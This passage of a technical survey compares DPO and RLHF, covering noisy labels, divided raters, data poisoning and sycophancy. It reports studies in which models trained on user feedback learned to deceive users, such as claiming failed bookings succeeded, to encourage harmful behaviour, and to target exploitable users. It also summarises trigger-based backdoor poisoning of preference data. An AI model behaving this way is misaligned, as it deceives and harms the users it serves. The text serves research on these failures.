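Gopalan and colleagues also proposed a repair, AuxDPO. It adds a free number to each response's implicit reward during training, so that the parameters no longer have to account for the whole reward. A penalty restricts these numbers to combinations that would leave RLHF's own update unchanged. In the example, responses 1 and 2 must get the same number. At t = −0.05 the implicit rewards are −0.5, 0.5 and 0, and adding 0.5, 0.5 and −1 gives 0, 1 and −1, which reproduces the true differences. DPO then gives the same result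 as RLHF, regardless of the counts.

In their tests on language models, AuxDPO usually beat DPO. After training on UltraFeedback, a general dataset of preferences, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39.3% of the questions on the MMLU-Pro knowledge test correctly with AuxDPO and 27.1% with DPO. Before training, it answered 25.4% correctly. But the comparison included only offline methods, so it doesn't show that AuxDPO closed a gap with RLHF. The free numbers might also help in some other way, such as by absorbing mislabeled pairs. Gopalan and colleagues also note that a dataset usually has far fewer pairs than a language model has parameters. A large model can probably fit almost any labels on its training pairs, so the conflict may be milder in a large model than in an example with one parameter.

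### Weak reward models and weak policies

A separate reward model helps only if it can express something the policy can't. Suppose the reward model in the last example could only give scores of the form (s, −s, 0), the same pattern that t produces. Data that mostly compare responses 1 and 3 would set s to 1, and RLHF would then move t to 0.1, as DPO does. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proves a general version of this result for training without a reference policy: if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards, and optimization is exact, online and offline training have the same solution.

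Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) worked through the other combinations in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They assumed unlimited data and judged each policy by its true mean reward minus the KL penalty.

| Reward model can express the true reward | Policy can express the optimum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good as DPO and sometimes better |
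| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good as RLHF and sometimes better |
| No | No | Equal if both can express the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

A single example, run in two directions, proves the middle rows. Responses 1 and 2 have a reward of 1, response 3 has a reward of 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The policy again has the form (e^t, e^(−t), 1), and every pair is equally common in the data. Comparisons of response 1 with response 3 push t up, and comparisons of response 2 with response 3 push it down by the same amount. DPO therefore stays at t = 0 whatever the value of β, and still produces response 3 a third of the time. RLHF at β = 0.1 moves t to about 10 or −10 and produces one of the good responses almost every time. Its mean reward rises from 0.67 to nearly 1, but it almost never produces the other good response.

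Now suppose the policy can set all three probabilities freely, but the reward model must score the third response halfway between the first two. The best scores it can give are then all equal, so RLHF leaves the policy unchanged. DPO reaches the true optimum, which at β = 1 cuts the worthless response to 16% and raises the mean reward to 0.84.

When both models are too weak, either method can win. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the reward model can express only a single set of scores, which places one of the good responses below the worthless one. RLHF still beats DPO, by 0.729 to 0.667, because DPO doesn't change the policy at all, while even this faulty reward shifts some probability away from the worthless response. In another example, a more expressive reward model makes RLHF worse than DPO, but by less than 0.00001. These examples don't show how often each method wins, or by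 how much.

Shi and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better with the weak policy, and DPO did better with the weak reward model. DPO also did better when both were weakened, which they attribute to the reward model being the weaker of the two. These runs used online DPO, which draws new responses from the policy, so they are only indirect evidence about basic DPO.

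They also attribute DPO's win over PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' experiment on film reviews to PPO's weak reward model. That can't be the whole explanation, since DPO also beat PPO when PPO used the true reward. In theory, RLHF with the true reward can't do worse than DPO, so PPO must have fallen short of its own optimum because of poor optimization, not because of what either model could express.

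### Learning from limited data

Reward models are often smaller than the policies they train. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, while its largest policy had 175 billion. Shi and colleagues argue that the policy needs the extra capacity because it has the harder task. If so, the difference in size doesn't show that the reward model is usually the weak part.

A reward model scores complete responses, but a policy writes one token at a time and has to adjust the probability of each token according to how well the response is likely to turn out. Suppose an answer about sourdough begins with "The dough", and the reference policy would complete it well half the time, for a reward of 1, and badly otherwise, for a reward of 0. Under the RLHF objective, the value of this opening is

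β · log(average of exp(reward/β) over the reference policy's completions)

which is 0.62 at β = 1. If the reference policy completed it well only 10% of the time, the value would be 0.16. The reward hasn't changed, but the policy's target has, because the target combines the reward with the habits of the reference policy. Even a simple rule for judging whole answers can therefore become a complicated rule for choosing tokens.

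This can make DPO need more data even when both models can express everything they need to. Shi and colleagues constructed a task with two-token responses in which the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. A reward model trained to favor such simple rules can reduce its error to the order of √(k log d / n) with n comparisons. DPO's error is at least of the order of d/n, because the rule is no longer simple when expressed as a policy. With d = 1,000, k = 5 and n = 2,000, these are 0.13 and 0.5, ignoring constants.

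At n = 100,000, however, the figures are 0.019 and 0.01, so the formulas no longer show that RLHF does better. The reward model's bound also relies on a penalty that favors rules with few features, and the standard reward-modelling loss has no such penalty. In an experiment without this special setup, Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, once as a reward model and once with DPO. As the data shrank, the reward model became more accurate than DPO's implicit reward at predicting which answer was better and which was safer.

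### Preferences that run in a circle

So far people's choices have followed the Bradley–Terry model. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, studied what happens to DPO when they don't. Their test uses the log-odds of each preference, log(p / (1 − p)), which the Bradley–Terry model equates with the difference between two scores. For any three responses, these differences must cancel:

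(s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) + (s_C − s_A) = 0

Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C, and 73% prefer C to A. Each preference has log-odds of 1, so the sum is 3, and no set of scores can produce these preferences. A group can have circular preferences even if each member ranks the responses consistently. If a third of people rank them A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A.

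Scores may also fail to fit preferences that have a consistent order. If 73% prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the Bradley–Terry model requires 88% to prefer A to C. If only 60% do, no set of scores fits all three percentages, even though A still ranks first and C last. When each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting scores predict about 61% for A over B, 61% for B over C and 72% for A over C.

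Wills and colleagues call the average squared sum over random triples the "triangle-curl", written I, and proved that it is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds. With a sufficiently large network, DPO's loss can come within about I/24 of the lowest loss that any predictor of people's choices could reach. It cannot come closer than δ²I/6 if all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. In the circular example, with responses drawn at random, I is 2. The bounds on the gap between DPO's loss and the lowest possible loss are then 0.024 and 0.083, and the actual gap is 0.074. A larger model can't reduce this gap, because it comes from using one score per response.

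RLHF's standard reward model also uses one score per response, so circular preferences don't necessarily make the two methods give different results. If both models can express any set of scores, they fit the same scores to the same data and produce the same policy. That policy is the right one when the preferences meet the Bradley–Terry condition.

In the symmetrical circle, the best scores are equal, so both methods leave the reference policy unchanged, which is reasonable when no response is better overall. The result is worse when the data are uneven. If nearly all comparisons are of A with B and of B with C, the best scores are about 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. If the reference policy gives all three equal probabilities, both methods at β = 1 would then produce A 67% of the time and C 9%, although 73% of people prefer C to A.

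The size of this effect in practice is still unknown. Wills and colleagues list estimating triangle-curl from data as future work. Their theorem also assumes that no preference is unanimous, so it doesn't cover pairs on which everyone agrees.

### The claim that RLHF's optimum must favor the chosen response

In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a different condition. They argue that DPO and RLHF optimize the same objective if and only if RLHF's optimal policy gives every chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. If the reference policy strongly favors the rejected response, RLHF's optimal policy may favor it too, and they argue that the two methods are then not equivalent.

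The equation on which they base this argument doesn't support it. Writing Δ for the log probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, RLHF's optimum satisfies

Δ* = Δ_ref + (r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) / β

This holds whether Δ* is positive or negative, because DPO's derivation uses only the difference between Δ* and Δ_ref. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues accept that the substitution is valid for either sign but maintain that the objectives still differ.

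A case that violates their condition shows why the objectives agree. Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B, β is 1, and the reference policy gives A 5% of the time and B 95%. RLHF's optimum multiplies the odds of A by e, which raises its probability to 12.5%. With 73% of the labels for A and 27% for B, DPO's loss is lowest when the implicit reward of A exceeds that of B by 1, which also requires the policy to give A 12.5% of the time. Both methods therefore leave B far more likely than A, even though most people prefer A.

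Their proof reaches the opposite conclusion by changing the labels. To show that the methods differ when the condition fails, they start from RLHF's optimum, make the chosen response slightly more likely, and find that DPO's loss falls. That step lowers the loss only if every label for the pair favors the same response. With such labels, DPO's loss falls whenever the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, whichever of the two RLHF's optimum favors. The same step would therefore prove that the methods differ even when the condition holds, which contradicts the other half of the theorem. The objectives differ in this proof because of the problem with unanimous labels that Azar and colleagues described, not because of the reference policy's ranking.

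Yang and colleagues also found that, for Llama 3 8B Instruct at β = 0.1, their condition failed for 45.5% of the pairs in a preference dataset. This figure is better read as an estimate of how often RLHF's own optimum would leave the rejected response more likely than the preferred one. It depends on the scale of the rewards, which looks too small. The average reward term in the equation was 0.20, which at β = 0.1 means a reward difference of 0.02. With that difference, people would choose the better response only 50.5% of the time. A difference of 1 would raise the term to 10, which is still small compared with the standard deviation of Δ_ref, 46.69. Δ_ref probably varies this much in part because longer responses have lower total probabilities.

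Their method, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds a margin to DPO's loss to push the chosen response ahead of the rejected one. To test it on poor reference policies, they trained the model to imitate rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the data, then applied each method to the rest. After correcting for length, DPO won 15% to 17% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, and CPO won 24% to 28%. The margin evidently helps when the reference policy is bad. But these tests didn't include RLHF, so they can't show that a bad reference policy makes DPO and RLHF give different results.

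Neither method guarantees that the chosen response ends up more likely than the rejected one, so that part of the argument still holds. Yang and colleagues say this of RLHF themselves, and describe the result as the optimal trade-off between reward and closeness to the reference policy. Wills and colleagues say that under DPO, the rejected response may remain more likely even if training raises the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's in every pair.

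Lowering β can reverse the reference policy's ranking, but β may have to be very low. In the example with 5% and 95%, A overtakes B only if β is below about 0.34. In the Llama data, a Δ_ref one standard deviation below zero is −47. A pair with that Δ_ref and the same reward difference as in the example would need a β below about 0.02, a fifth of DPO's usual setting.

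## Raters who are mistaken, manipulated or divided

A preference label records which response someone chose but not why. DPO's loss contains no other information about the raters, so a mistake has the same effect on the policy as a considered preference. RLHF has this problem too, because it trains its reward model with the same loss.

Suppose a user asks whether rice left on the counter overnight is safe to eat. One answer says that reheating will make it perfectly safe, which is wrong because some bacteria in rice produce a toxin that survives cooking. The other answer says that the rice may well be unsafe and that it would be better to throw it away. If raters choose the confident answer 70% of the time, its reward under the Bradley–Terry model is higher than the correct answer's by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

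At β = 0.1, RLHF's optimal policy multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by e^(0.85/0.1), or about 4,800. The same policy minimizes DPO's loss. If the reference policy gave the wrong answer 1% of the time and the correct one 99%, the trained policy would give the wrong one 98% of the time.

IPO moves the policy much less. If the two answers appear equally often in the data, the wrong one has a win rate of 0.6, because half of its opponents are copies of itself and it wins half of those comparisons. The correct one has a win rate of 0.4. With IPO's coefficient also at 0.1, the odds of the wrong answer rise by a factor of e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7, and its probability rises from 1% to 7%. IPO limits the damage but still moves the model toward the wrong answer, and it limits the effect of good labels in the same way. If 70% of raters had chosen the correct answer, IPO would have multiplied its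 odds by only about 7. Raising DPO's β to 0.42 would give the same result.

KTO also moves the policy toward the wrong answer when most raters favor it. If raters give the confident answer a thumbs-up 70% of the time and the hedged one 30% of the time, KTO's loss falls as the confident answer becomes more likely and the hedged one less likely. The minority's labels eventually balance the majority's in DPO, but they never do in KTO with its default weights, although KTO's updates shrink as the policy moves.

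Other prompts in the data might correct the error. If raters usually prefer accurate answers on those prompts, a reward model may learn to score accuracy highly and rank the rice answers correctly, and a policy trained with DPO may generalize in the same way. This doesn't help if raters favor a confident tone on most prompts, because tone then predicts their labels better than accuracy does.

Additional information can reverse the direction in which the policy moves. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes RDPO, which adds separate ratings to the preference labels. Its optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β + s/β₁), where s is the response's rating and a lower β₁ gives the ratings more influence. If a careful reviewer rates the correct answer about the rice one point higher, the policy moves toward it whenever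 β₁ is below about 0.12. The correction comes from the reviewer's knowledge, and ratings from the same mistaken raters would push the policy further toward the wrong answer.

### Training on users' approval

Basic offline training removes one source of bad feedback, because raters don't score new responses from the policy that might exploit their weaknesses. However, developers often repeat offline training in rounds with new responses each time, which can bring the problem back.

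Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did this with KTO and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. In each round, the current model talked to simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated its responses, and KTO then trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. The simulated users rewarded harmful behavior in four settings, and the model learned it in all of them:

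- In therapy-like conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked responses that supported them. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of booking at all.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead.
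- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.

These behaviors appeared within a few rounds, although the starting model had safety training and mostly behaved well. Larger models, including the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, developed them too.

Not every user would reward such responses, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Even when only 2% were exploitable, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions. It encouraged harmful behavior in those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. This happened even when the descriptions did not call the exploitable users gullible. This kind of harm is hard to detect with general tests. The model trained with 2% exploitable users scored no worse than the original model on standard benchmarks for sycophancy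 and toxicity.

Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data to each round did little in the therapy setting, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. It also improved the benchmark scores, which could give developers false confidence. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

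Williams and colleagues attribute the manipulation to the feedback rather than to KTO. In preliminary experiments, they found similar results with a variant of expert iteration, a method that repeatedly trains a model on its own best outputs. They expect stronger training methods to make the manipulation more effective. But because they trained on fresh samples from the model in every round, the experiment doesn't show what a single round of KTO on a fixed dataset would do. A dataset collected from the well-behaved starting model would contain few manipulative responses to reinforce. The users were also simulated, and the researchers call their feedback in the advice setting unrealistic.

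Later work has used feedback from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether users of the Meta AI chatbot will respond to a message with a "Love" reaction. Its developers optimized this signal together with a reward model for helpfulness, based on expert comparisons, and another for safety.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot whose developers decided against optimizing users' approval directly. In a small study, the predicted chance of a thumbs-up had tracked their ordinary reward model closely, but they found several biases that reinforcement learning could exploit. Users often skipped the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and gave it to the final answer, so the signal favored long answers over useful questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery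 is common. Some kinds of conversation attract more approval than others, so a model could predict thumbs-ups from the kind of conversation without judging the response. The developers now use these predictions only as extra scores for ranking candidate responses.

These biases are present in the thumbs-ups before anyone fits a reward model, so KTO would learn from them too. Some users also deliberately reward harmful answers. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real conversation in which a user praised a model after getting around its safety training.

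### Raters who want different things

Raters can also disagree without anyone being mistaken. Training then has to combine their preferences, and comparisons alone don't contain enough information to do so. Consider two groups of people who compare response A with response B:

- In the first group, everyone values A 0.07 points more than B.
- In the second group, 70% value A 1 point more, and 30% value B 4 points more.

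If each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, A wins 51.7% of the comparisons in both groups. But in the second group, B's average value is half a point higher than A's. A developer who sees only anonymous labels can't tell the two groups apart, however many labels there are. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that if there are at least two kinds of user, no method can always learn from anonymous comparisons which response has the highest average reward.

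Both DPO and RLHF rank responses by their Borda count, the win rate that IPO uses as its reward. The Borda count gives little weight to strong preferences, because even a rater who strongly prefers a response can't choose it more than 100% of the time.

Shirali and colleagues illustrate the effect with summaries of three lengths and three equally large groups of users.

| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average reward | Borda count |
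|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.9% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.2% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.9% |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. If the reference policy produces each length equally often, DPO at β = 0.1 raises the share of medium summaries to 36%. A policy trained on the average reward would lower it to 2%.

The ranking therefore also depends on which responses people compare. Shirali and colleagues used answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions to estimate the preferences of different groups. For 20% of the questions, they could change the ranking by changing how often each option appeared in the comparisons.

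DPO can do better when it is known which labels come from the same person. In the example with two groups, suppose each person makes the same comparison twice. The two choices agree about 50% of the time in the first group and 71% in the second, because most people in the second have clearer preferences. Shirali and colleagues use such links to estimate how much people disagree, then add a correction to DPO's loss. In a small simulation, the correction brought DPO's policy closer to the one with the best average reward.

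Shirali and colleagues also considered the case in which a member of every group labels every pair. A modified version of DPO can then find the best policy for the average reward, but it learns only from pairs on which all groups agree. In the summary example, the three groups agree about a short and a medium summary only 9% of the time, so the method discards the other 91% of the data. When the groups do agree, they favor the short summary 73% of the time, because the group that strongly prefers short summaries almost never chooses a medium one. They proved that with more than three groups, any direct loss that finds the best policy must discard every pair on which the groups disagree.

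An explicit reward model avoids this waste. Developers can train one for each group, average the models' scores, relabel the data with the average, and run DPO. The separate reward model that DPO was meant to eliminate is useful here, but this approach requires developers to know which group each rater belongs to and to train several models.

Shirali and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B on chatbot conversations, with simulated groups that preferred long, short or medium-length text. When a random group labeled each pair, an ordinary reward model agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and DPO's implicit reward did so on 67.4%. Training on labels that all groups agreed on raised these figures to 93.9% and 71.7%. The gap was the same size with and without disagreement, so disagreement doesn't explain why DPO did worse than the reward model.

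The average reward is itself a debatable goal, because it assumes that one person's four points mean the same as another's. In the Bradley–Terry model, people who choose consistently appear to have stronger preferences than people who waver, but they may just be more careful. Shirali and colleagues call how to combine preferences a social and policy question.

### How much average benefit DPO and RLHF can lose

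Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how badly this can go. They assume each user assigns every response a utility u between 0 and 1, and prefers x to y with probability σ(k(u(x) − u(y))). Here k, which is unrelated to the KL coefficient, sets how reliably people choose what they value more. At k = 4.6, someone choosing between the best and worst possible responses picks the best 99% of the time.

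A method's distortion is the highest average utility any allowed policy could reach, divided by the average utility the method achieves in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means users may get only half the average utility that was possible. Gölz and colleagues assume the policy can express any distribution over responses, so DPO and RLHF have the same distortion.

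If each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

which is 2.34 at k = 4.6. Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy within the same KL divergence of the reference. DPO and RLHF do worse, as the table shows for large k.

| Setting | DPO and RLHF | Nash learning |
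|---|---|---|
| No limit on KL divergence | At least about k, at most of order k² | About k/2 |
| Limited KL divergence | Can grow exponentially with k | About k/2 |
| Limited KL divergence, and the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently | No upper limit | About k/2 |

The exponential growth comes from a mismatch between the responses people compare and those the policy can produce. For example, let k be 5 and suppose that users assign these utilities to three responses:

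| Response | 97% of users | 3% of users | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.03 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |

If nearly every comparison involves C, then A wins 3.2% of its comparisons and B wins 3.6%, so DPO and RLHF give B a higher reward than A. This doesn't matter if the policy can produce C, which has by far the highest reward. But if the reference policy's probability for C is so close to zero that the limit on KL divergence keeps C rare, both methods favor B over A. They do so although 71% of users would prefer A to B and A's average utility is more than six times as high. Nash learning avoids this mistake because it uses the direct comparison between A and B.

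These are worst cases, and they don't show how much utility DPO loses in practice. Gölz and colleagues leave open how high the distortion can be when the compared responses come from the reference policy itself, which is a common way of collecting data. Developers usually implement Nash learning by having the policy compete against itself during training, so it lacks DPO's simplicity. A high average utility also doesn't guarantee that a minority is treated fairly.

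### Random errors in the labels

Some wrong labels are accidents, such as a click on the wrong button. If every label has the same chance of being reversed, and that chance is below one half, the errors weaken a preference without changing its direction. For example, if 90% of people prefer A and 40% of the labels are reversed, A still wins 58% of the comparisons. With enough data, DPO would still learn to favor A, but less strongly.

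Many people expect DPO to cope worse than RLHF with the limitations of real datasets. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) says that an explicit reward model smooths out noisy labels, while DPO overfits to its training pairs and is highly sensitive to noise.

Theory gives little reason to think that DPO and reward modeling differ fundamentally in their sensitivity to noise. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) studies simplified models in which the reward, or the policy's log-probability up to a constant for each prompt, is a weighted sum of known features. Fitting a reward model and running DPO then both amount to logistic regression on the same labels. On this account, any difference in sensitivity to noise must come from aspects of real training that the simplified models leave out, such as network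 size or training time.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) compared the methods directly on a film-review task like Rafailov and colleagues'. The experiment used GPT-2 Large and 10,000 preference pairs, with 40% of the labels reversed at random. The table shows the average reward after training.

| Method | Clean labels | 40% reversed | 40% reversed, with corrected loss |
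|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| RLHF with PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

IPO scored 0.82 on the noisy labels, so its finite target did not protect it. DPO did better than PPO here, contrary to the survey's claim, but the result comes from one task and a small model. The result also depends on when training stops, since DPO's average reward on noisy labels was 0.93 after 200 steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 after 600.

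The corrected loss works by subtracting the expected effect of the errors. If L is DPO's loss for the label as recorded and L′ is the loss for the opposite label, the corrected loss is

((1 − ε)L − εL′) / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose 40% of labels are wrong (ε = 0.4), and a pair has a loss of L under its true label and L′ under the opposite label. The corrected loss is 3L − 2L′ when the recorded label is right and 3L′ − 2L when it is wrong. The average is 0.6(3L − 2L′) + 0.4(3L′ − 2L) = L, which is the loss on clean data. Chowdhury and colleagues improved PPO by applying the same correction to the reward model.

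The correction makes each label less informative, so training needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data, or about 1.6 times as much at ε = 0.1 and 25 times as much at ε = 0.4. It also strengthens the updates by adding ε/(1 − 2ε) to the weight on each pair, which is 2 at ε = 0.4. The weight therefore no longer shrinks toward zero as the policy moves toward a recorded choice. In a dataset with one label per pair, the corrected loss worsens the problem of unanimous preferences because it keeps pushing the two responses' probabilities apart.

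Chowdhury and colleagues also tried the method on Anthropic's dialogue data, whose true error rate is unknown. When they assumed a rate of 10%, the corrected loss raised Llama 2 7B's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses by 51% over its starting level, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO.

The correction requires errors to be random, with the same known rate on every pair. It can make systematic errors worse. In the rice example, 70% of raters chose the wrong answer. If developers assume that 10% of labels are random errors, the corrected loss treats the data as if 75% of raters truly preferred the wrong answer. At β = 0.1, DPO then multiplies the wrong answer's odds by about 59,000, compared with 4,800 without the correction. If developers assume an error rate of 30%, the corrected loss treats the preference as unanimous, and DPO raises the wrong answer's odds without limit.

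### Deliberate poisoning

An attacker can choose which labels to change, so the errors aren't random. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) develops versions of DPO for this case. It calls label flipping a practical attack because the attacker doesn't have to add many new pairs to the dataset.

Corrections for random errors can increase an attacker's influence. Zhou and colleagues considered datasets in which developers deliberately reverse some labels at random so that nobody can be sure what any individual rater chose. They proved weaker guarantees for both DPO and RLHF when an attacker changes the labels after this step instead of before it. A possible reason is that the corrected loss treats a label changed afterwards as one that has already been randomized. At ε = 0.4, such a label shifts the loss five times as much, on average, as one changed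 beforehand.

It is unclear whether DPO is easier to poison than RLHF. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) studied backdoor attacks, which make a model behave badly only when a prompt contains a trigger. They added a trigger to some of the prompts in Anthropic's dialogue data and swapped the chosen and rejected responses. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or about 212 pairs, was enough to make models trained with DPO produce harmful responses. They contrast this with a figure of about 4% for PPO.

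That comparison favors PPO more than it should. The 4% figure comes from an earlier study, and the 0.5% figure applies only when the attacker selects the most influential pairs, which requires first training a model on the clean data. With randomly selected pairs, DPO also needed about 4% to 5%. However, Pathmanathan and colleagues report that selecting pairs by their reward difference had not made the earlier attack on PPO more efficient, so DPO may have a weakness that PPO lacks. Poisoning DPO without a trigger was much harder. Even with selected pairs, the attacker had to reverse about 25% of the labels to match the effect of reversing 50% at random.

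A theoretical comparison by Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, suggests the opposite. They calculated how many poisoned pairs an attacker needs to produce a chosen target policy. The further the target is from the reference policy, the more resistant DPO becomes relative to RLHF, because DPO tends to stay closer to the reference. But their version of DPO adds a penalty for moving the policy's parameters away from those of the reference policy. Basic DPO has no such penalty, and without it their lower bound on the number of poisoned pairs disappears. The bound is also uninformative when there is plenty of clean data, unless the target is very far from the reference policy.

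## Sycophancy in models trained on preference pairs

Sycophancy, the tendency to put agreeing with or flattering users ahead of accuracy or good advice, is one of the best-known side effects attributed to RLHF. Researchers have measured it before and after DPO in models whose developers publish every stage of training, so it is a good test of whether changing the method removes a known problem.

### When optimization amplifies agreement

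Suppose a user says that blood is blue until it meets the air and asks the model to confirm this. The model can agree or correct the mistake. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimization makes agreement more common. They started from RLHF's optimal policy, which multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. If the reference policy agrees with probability p, the optimal policy's probability of agreeing is higher by

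p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's agreeing responses, m₀ is the same average over its corrections, and Z is the average over all its responses. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

At a high β, whether training makes the model agree more often depends on which kind of response has the higher average reward. At a low β, a few responses with very high rewards can outweigh the rest. Suppose the reference policy agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time and corrects them otherwise, and every correction has a reward of 1. One in ten of the agreeing responses is so warm and well written that its reward is 2, and the others have a reward of 0. Corrections have the higher average reward (1 against 0.2), and at β = 1 agreement falls to 13%, but at β = 0.1 it rises to 99.8%.

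Shapira and colleagues add that a model that almost never agrees with false claims is at little risk of becoming more sycophantic, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. This holds only for weak optimization. In the earlier example about rice, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 raised the probability of a wrong answer from 1% to 98%.

For weak optimization, they also traced the condition back to the comparisons. It depends on the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response, averaged over all pairs of one agreeing response and one correction. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, this average equals the mean reward of agreeing responses minus that of corrections, so agreement rises when the average is positive. The average can be negative even when agreeing responses win most comparisons. If raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in 90% of pairs, but only 1% of the time in the other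 10%, it wins 54% of comparisons overall. The average log-odds is still slightly negative (−0.09), so weak optimization makes agreement a little less common.

Shapira and colleagues write about RLHF, but this argument does not require an explicit reward model. The formula follows from the form of the optimal policy, which DPO shares under the conditions described earlier, and the log-odds depend only on the raters. If raters favor agreement, DPO should amplify it too.

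Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward of every response that agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is β log(m₁/m₀), or 0.77 in the example at β = 0.1. They proved that this penalty gives the policy closest to RLHF's optimum among those that agree no more often than the reference policy. DPO has no separate reward to adjust, but its loss could include the same correction. The penalty would be added to the difference between the implicit rewards when the chosen response agrees with the false claim, and subtracted when the rejected response does. Both versions need a reliable way to detect agreement.

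Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests or defends a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing responses and 64 corrections and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. These rates come from responses a model was instructed to write, so they may differ for responses a policy would give without such instructions.

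In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company first blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update had done well in the usual pre-release tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy. A pipeline without a reward model could fail in the same way. KTO can train directly on such ratings, and when researchers tried it with simulated users, the model learned to please them. But the GPT-4o case also suggests that a good reward model can limit sycophancy.

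### Delta learning

The theory traces sycophancy to raters who favor agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a large increase in sycophancy in a model whose training data showed no such preference. The model was OLMo 3 7B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which trained it with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check supplies the reward.

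Nearly half of OLMo 3's preference pairs come from delta learning, which doesn't require anyone to compare responses. A strong model writes every chosen response and a weak one writes every rejected response, on the assumption that the strong model's answer is usually better. OLMo 3's developers used two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. For most of the remaining pairs, GPT-4.1 selected the responses from the output of 23 models.

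Blank and colleagues tested sycophancy with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all the models in their study answered correctly. After each correct answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" or "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong," without naming another answer. OLMo 3 changed its answer to a wrong one 12.5% of the time after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after RLVR. With the most effective objection, the rate rose from 65% after SFT to 92% after DPO, while with the least effective one the model never changed its answer at either stage. Several of the objections order the model to correct itself, so part of the increase may reflect a greater tendency to follow instructions.

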